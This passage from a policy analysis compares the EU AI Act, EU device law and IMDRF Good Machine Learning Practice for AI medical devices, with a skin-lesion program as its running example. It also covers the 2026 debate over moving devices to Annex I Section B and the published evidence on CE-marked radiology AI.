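The AI Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, but it doesn't define "independent". Under GMLP, developers should consider whether training and test data are linked by patient, site or collection method. For example, if the company trains the skin program on one photo of a mole and tests it on another photo of the same mole, it may just recognise the mole. If most melanoma photos in both sets come from one clinic, it may learn to recognise that clinic's camera. In both cases, the test results would make the program look more accurate than it is. The MDCG and the Board expect the Commission's future guidelines on Article 10 to cover the separation of data sets.

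The word "validation" can also cause confusion. In the AI Act, "validation data" are data for tuning a model during development, whereas in device regulation, validation means confirming that the finished product meets the requirements for its intended use. The IMDRF recommends stating the context whenever the word refers to tuning. This is good advice for EU manufacturers, who have to use both meanings in one technical file.

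GMLP also sets a higher standard than the Act for how people and AI work together. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether this works. Principle 7 calls for an assessment of the human-AI team in its real setting. For the skin program, a company could have dermatologists judge the same moles with and without the program, then compare the melanomas they miss and the harmless moles they want to remove. A program that is very accurate alone could still add little if doctors ignore its correct warnings, or do harm if they stop looking closely at moles it labels safe.

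Principle 5 concerns the reference standard, which the AI Act covers only through general rules about labelling and assumptions. A laboratory can confirm a melanoma from a tissue sample, but doctors rarely remove a mole that looks harmless. The "harmless" labels in a data set may therefore be one doctor's opinion, and the program could learn that doctor's mistakes. Under GMLP, the company should document why it chose its standard and understand the standard's limitations.

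### Where the AI Act goes further

Risk management under the AI Act must also cover risks to fundamental rights, which GMLP and the MDR's safety and performance requirements don't cover as a general category. Suppose the skin program often rejects photos of dark skin as unreadable and asks for new ones. It may miss no cancers, but patients with dark skin would wait longer for the same service. The company could treat this as a minor usability problem under the MDR, but the AI Act would require it to consider whether the program discriminates. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the manufacturer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

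Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that the manufacturer and the hospital can identify risks and monitor the system's operation. If a patient turns out to have a melanoma, a log could show what score the program gave the mole months earlier and which version of the model was running. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, so device manufacturers have to decide what to record.

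*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from the way people and AI divide the work. In the melanoma case, the log might show a correct warning but not whether the doctor saw it or why the doctor disagreed. This gap is real, but Article 12 as written doesn't clearly require manufacturers to fill it. Recording every decision a doctor makes would also raise privacy questions.

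The MDCG and the Board treat human oversight as one of the manufacturer's risk controls. Safe design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, then information. Article 14 mentions a "stop" button, but they advise against allowing intervention while a highly autonomous surgical robot is performing a critical step, because interrupting it could endanger the patient. This fits the law, which requires oversight "as appropriate and proportionate" and a system that halts in a safe state.

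The biggest change for hospitals is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the duties of deployers. The MDR puts few duties on hospitals that merely use a finished device, and GMLP is mostly about development. A dermatology department that uses the skin program would have to:

- follow the instructions and put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of oversight
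- make sure that the photos it feeds in suit the program's purpose, as far as it controls them
- monitor the program, and stop using it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities if it appears to present a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the purpose calls for it.

Six months may well be too short here, because a missed melanoma can take longer than that to come to light.

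Patients gain less from Article 26. Deployers must tell people that high-risk AI is used in decisions about them only if the system is listed in Annex III, which the skin program is not. A public hospital also doesn't have to assess the program's impact on fundamental rights before using it, because that duty applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2) (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*).

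The AI Act also leaves a gap in home use. Someone who checks a mole with an app at home is a "user" under the MDR but not a "deployer" under the AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use from that term. If no clinic is involved, Article 26 may therefore not require anyone to oversee the app. The patient has to rely on the app's design and on the instructions for lay people that the MDR requires.

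### Planned changes in the US and the EU

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress created this option for all kinds of devices in December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

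The EU rule on planned changes works in much the same way, with a notified body in the FDA's place. Under both systems, the first version has to meet the requirements by itself, so the company could not launch a skin program that fails on dark skin and promise to fix it later through planned retraining.

US device law explicitly exempts changes within the plan from a new submission, whereas in the EU only non-binding joint guidance extends the AI Act's rule to the MDR. The FDA has also published much more detail on what a plan should contain and reviews all the plans, while EU notified bodies could differ in how much retraining they accept. The EU rule is clearer on disclosure, since Article 13 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to describe planned changes in the instructions.

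The two systems may move closer together. Until 8 December 2025, the IMDRF (2025) consulted on a draft about the essential principles and content of such plans, and the MDCG and the Board expect the final text to serve as a basis for EU guidance. According to an IMDRF progress report (2026), comments on the draft included a request to clarify how regulators authorise a modified plan. The working group intended to submit a final draft in September 2026.

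### Voluntary principles and binding law

GMLP offers no certification and imposes no penalties for non-compliance. The IMDRF describes the principles as a "call to action" to regulators and standards organisations. Regulators outside the EU have mainly used them as a basis for their own guidance. The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* page now refers readers to the IMDRF's version. In the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the British, American and Canadian regulators build on principles 7 and 9 to advise companies on how to inform users.

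Although GMLP is voluntary, its principles can affect whether a device reaches the market. If the skin program's test photos overlap with its training photos, an FDA reviewer can reject the results as evidence under US device law.

The AI Act is binding. Under Article 99, breaches of most duties of manufacturers and deployers can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

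The best argument for GMLP is that regulators with very different laws can agree on it, so a company can use one development process for several markets. Its main weakness is that the companies that most need it are the most likely to ignore it. In theory, regulators can update it faster than a law, but the 2025 principles closely match those of 2021. The newer detail is in the draft framework, which covers a device from planning to withdrawal and includes risks such as clinicians losing their skills, or a device getting worse because another company changed the general-purpose model inside it. The IMDRF states, however, that the framework is neither regulation nor guidance.

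The AI Act applies to those companies and to the hospitals that use their products. Its main weakness is vague wording. Two notified bodies could disagree on whether the same skin program's photos are "sufficiently representative", and the harmonised standards that should help them decide are late. Industry also argues that the Act duplicates device law.

Until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers can use GMLP to make the Act's general terms concrete. The company behind the skin program could separate its test data by patient and clinic, report results for each skin type and measure how well doctors perform when using the program. This would be good evidence for the notified body, but it wouldn't create the legal presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

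## Should AI medical devices stay under the full AI Act?

AI medical devices remain under the full AI Act for now, because lawmakers kept them there in mid-2026 after Parliament had voted to take them out of most of it. But the pending reform of device law proposes the same change, and Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. Moving devices would put the whole product under one law and one set of authorities, which is the best argument for doing it. The best argument against is that device law has no specific rules on training data or on how hospitals use AI, and the Commission might not add them in time.

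### How devices stayed in Section A

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* lists three parts of the proposal that mattered most to device makers: a later start for the high-risk rules, more room for supervised and real-world testing, and a clearer link between the AI Act and device law. The proposal left the MDR and IVDR in Section A of Annex I.

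On 16 December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), or COM(2025) 1023, went much further. This separate bill would simplify the MDR and IVDR and move both to Section B, where AI requirements apply only through the product's own law. Within about a month, the Commission had asked lawmakers to adjust the AI Act's rules for devices and to take devices out of most of them.

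Parliament tried to make the move early, through the first bill. Its amendments, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 26 March 2026, would have moved every law in Section A to Section B, including those on toys and lifts. National governments, negotiating in the Council, wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly. The deal of 7 May moved only the machinery law. MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, acknowledged that the Council's position had prevailed and called the device law reform the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

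Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules for AI devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The regulation also lets the Commission reduce overlap without moving any law. Under the new Article 2(13), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Delegated acts are binding rules that the Commission writes and that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission may limit a duty only where a Section A law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and only if overall protection doesn't fall.

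The Commission might decide, for example, that the MDR's rules on quality systems already cover parts of Article 17. It would struggle to justify the same decision for Article 10, because the MDR has no comparable rules on training data. Article 26, which sets duties for hospitals and other deployers, isn't on the list, so the Commission can't use this power to relax those duties.

### What did the health committee decide on 3 December?

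The committee adopted its position on the device law reform that day, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. Its lead negotiator is Oliver Schenk, a German member of the centre-right EPP group.

The clearest evidence of what the committee decided on Annex I is a press release from an opponent, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies. On the day of the vote, it warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This suggests that the committee supported the move to Section B, at least in part. But the press release is weak evidence of the exact terms, which matter because the move would be much safer if it took effect only once device law had equivalent AI rules.

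After the committee's vote, the plenary still has to support a position, and Parliament and the Council then have to agree on one text. In July, member states were still examining the proposal, according to the International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026). The Council is probably the bigger obstacle for the AI part, since governments had refused the same move two months earlier. They did accept it for machinery, with safeguards written into the law.

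The rest of the reform is much less controversial. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body, welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, says reform is necessary because the current rules have raised costs and made some essential devices harder to get. It adds that simplification must not weaken safety standards or transparency.

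The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the reform, on the grounds that the basic features of existing law would stay the same (Council of the EU, 2026). That reasonably describes many of the changes to device law, but not the move to Section B, which would exempt these products from most of the AI Act.

### What would a move to Section B change?

Under Article 2(2) of the amended AI Act, only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 6(1) sets the test for high-risk AI, and Article 60a lets member states allow real-world testing. The remaining articles mostly amend other product laws or deal with transition and review. Three more articles, on regulatory sandboxes (test environments under official supervision), apply only once the product's own law contains the AI requirements.

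| Subject | Devices stay in Section A | Devices move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Data, logging, oversight and accuracy (Articles 8 to 15) | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Apply only as far as device law adopts them |
| Notified bodies | Must apply for an AI Act designation | Need only their device designation |
| Duties of hospitals (Article 26) | Apply | Don't apply |
| Use of sensitive data to correct bias (Article 4a) | Allowed under strict conditions | No permission under the AI Act |
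| Real-world testing | Article 60 | Article 60a, if the member state allows it |
| Fines | AI Act fines | Penalties that each member state sets under device law |

Manufacturers, too, would lose something, namely Article 4a's permission to use sensitive data (see the row on sensitive data), because that article doesn't apply to Section B products. The company with the skin-lesion program would then need patients' consent or another basis in privacy law to check its results by ethnic origin.

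Article 2(2) could also leave riskier devices with fewer duties under the Act than low-risk ones, because it restricts the Act only for high-risk systems. Read literally, it would still require the maker of a low-risk fertility app to support AI literacy among its staff, but not the maker of a class III diagnostic program. Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, is also missing from the list of provisions that would still apply to high-risk devices. Lawmakers can hardly have intended to permit banned practices in the riskiest products, and courts might well read the text differently, but the text would be easy to correct before devices move.

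The AI requirements would then have to enter device law through the Commission. Article 5(8) of the reform proposal would empower it to amend the MDR's general safety and performance requirements by delegated act, as the German Medical Association (2026) explains. A power isn't a duty, however, and the treatment of machinery shows how lawmakers can do it more securely. For machinery, the 2026 amendment:

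- obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts that reflect Articles 8 to 15, as well as the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents
- requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act
- sets 2 August 2028 as the date by which those acts must apply
- lets manufacturers use the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own.

If devices moved without similar terms, they could carry the high-risk label for a time without facing any specific AI requirements. Suppose the reform took effect in early 2028 and the Commission needed two more years to write the new rules. The company with the skin program would still have to prove to its notified body that the program was safe and performed as claimed. But the notified body could no longer use the AI Act's power to refuse a certificate because of poor training data, and no clinic would have to keep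 the program's logs.

The reform could also come too late to spare manufacturers from complying with the AI Act directly. If it took effect in 2029, manufacturers of new devices would first have to meet the Act's requirements and then switch to the new device rules. Gilbert, a commentator interviewed by Medical Device Network, supports putting AI requirements into the MDR but expects a "disorderly transition" before anyone sees the benefits.

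### The proposed change to Rule 11

The reform would also change Rule 11, under which software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment always needs assessment by a notified body. The new wording would tie the software's class more closely to how serious the patient's situation is, so some low-risk software could move down to class I. Commission official Nada Alkhayat presented the proposed changes to software rules at a conference in Brussels in February 2026. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that speakers there expected the changes to clarify how such products are classified.

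The new rule would affect which devices count as high-risk under the AI Act, even if devices stayed in Section A. For example, if it put an app that uses AI to choose exercises for mild back pain in class I, the maker could certify the app without a notified body, so the app would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1). Neither the outside check under device law nor the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would then apply.

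That may be fine for back exercises. But the class depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, and a company could state a less serious purpose than the one doctors actually use the program for. No notified body would question that description before sale, so the authorities might notice only once the product was in use. The skin program would probably stay in a higher class under any sensible wording, because a missed melanoma can kill.

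### The case for moving devices

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the industry's main argument, which is that the risk of the AI can't be separated from the risk of the device. Whether a false alarm matters depends on what the doctor does next, and a clinical evaluation under the MDR examines that. The MDR's general safety and performance requirements, in Annex I, already cover software. MedTech Europe wants to add specific AI requirements there that explicitly reflect the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems.

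MedTech Europe cites software that helps pathologists find cancer and glucose monitors that use AI, both made by its members. The makers already have to prove clinical validity and monitor their products after sale, and the association argues that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. But the association overstates the problem, because the AI requirements are already part of the single device assessment.

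The two laws do duplicate each other elsewhere, though. The company has to apply two definitions of a major change, and its notified body needs a second designation, which could cause a bottleneck in 2028. A move to Section B would remove both problems. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that complying with both laws would make regulation more complex and delay market access. BVMed, the German industry association, also supports the move.

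DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital companies, estimates that complying with the AI Act costs a small firm up to €600,000 in the first year. That could be decisive for a start-up with one product. But the figure is an upper limit from an organisation that lobbies for lighter rules. The MDR also already requires device makers to do much of the work, so only the rest should count as a cost of the AI Act.

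It is also unclear how much of that money a move would save. Suppose a firm spent €400,000 of the €600,000 on collecting and labelling better training data. If the Commission copied Article 10 into device law, the firm would still have to spend the €400,000. Otherwise it would save the money, but patients would lose Article 10's protection. Advocates of the move can fairly promise savings on duplicated paperwork, but not large savings with unchanged requirements.

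Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, expects the requirements to be much the same in either section. This is plausible for product design, since a competent notified body would ask about bias and test data under any law. It fits the position of hospitals less well, and it depends on the Commission actually writing the new rules.

### The case for keeping them

The German Medical Association makes the most specific objection, which concerns deployers' duties under Article 26. The Commission's new power concerns requirements for devices, which bind the manufacturer. The Association therefore doubts that the proposed method can protect patients as well as the AI Act does.

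For example, the instructions for an X-ray program could tell hospitals to have a trained radiologist check every result. Under Article 26, a hospital that ignored this would breach the AI Act. If medical devices moved to Section B, the hospital might still breach national rules on medical care or on operating devices, but those differ between countries. MedTech Europe's plan to reflect the AI Act's whole high-risk chapter in Annex I of the MDR doesn't solve this problem, because duties on hospitals don't belong in that annex. Lawmakers could instead add an article on deployers to the MDR itself, or keep Article 26 in force for devices.

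Before Parliament's vote in March, Health Action International, a non-profit that works on medicines policy, made a broader objection in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It warned that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The first warning is right for the period before new device rules apply, but the second is too strong as a general claim, because good delegated acts with a firm deadline could close most of the gap for manufacturers.

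MedTech Europe agrees with critics that there is a "real" risk of a transition period in which neither law clearly applies. Since both sides accept this risk, the lack of a binding deadline is hard to defend.

The TÜV-Verband had already warned in September, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, that the device reform might also take devices out of the AI Act. Its members sell testing and certification, so they have a financial interest in strict rules. That interest is less clear on Annex I, because notified bodies would still assess most AI devices under the MDR and would not need a second designation. They have much more to lose from the change to Rule 11, which could remove some products from their assessment altogether.

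### Does device law alone secure good evidence?

The case for a second law would be weaker if device law already ensured strong evidence for AI. Two reviews of radiology software offer a partial test of whether it does. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 CE-marked AI products from 54 companies and searched for peer-reviewed studies of each. They sorted the studies into six levels. The first two cover technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, and the other four cover effects on doctors' decisions, treatment, patients' health and costs to society.

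They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of the 100 products, and only 18 had a study at level 3 or above. Antonissen, Tryfonos, Houben and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with studies published up to March 2023, by which time there were 173 products from 90 companies.

| Finding | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
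| Products with evidence at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% |
| Number of papers | 237 | 639 |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

The evidence clearly improved before any of the AI Act's high-risk rules applied. That helps the industry's case, although the improvement may partly reflect the extra time companies and researchers had to publish. About a third of the products still had no published study, and more than two thirds had none that assessed more than accuracy. The small falls in independent and prospective studies could be due to chance.

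Neither review is a good test of the MDR. The MDR took effect in May 2021, so the products in the first review had mostly received their CE marks under older, weaker rules, and transitional provisions let many such products stay on sale for years. Manufacturers also submit unpublished evidence to notified bodies. A product without a published paper may therefore have a good clinical file, but a hospital that wants to buy it can't easily check.

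The AI Act wouldn't fill most of this gap either. Its rules on data and accuracy would help a hospital judge whether a program suits its patients, but they don't require companies to show in a trial that patients live longer or recover faster, or to publish their studies in a journal. The MDR does require a public summary of safety and clinical performance, but only for implants and class III devices, and most radiology AI is in a lower class. Extending that summary to all AI devices that need a notified body would give hospitals more usable evidence than moving medical devices between the two sections of Annex I.
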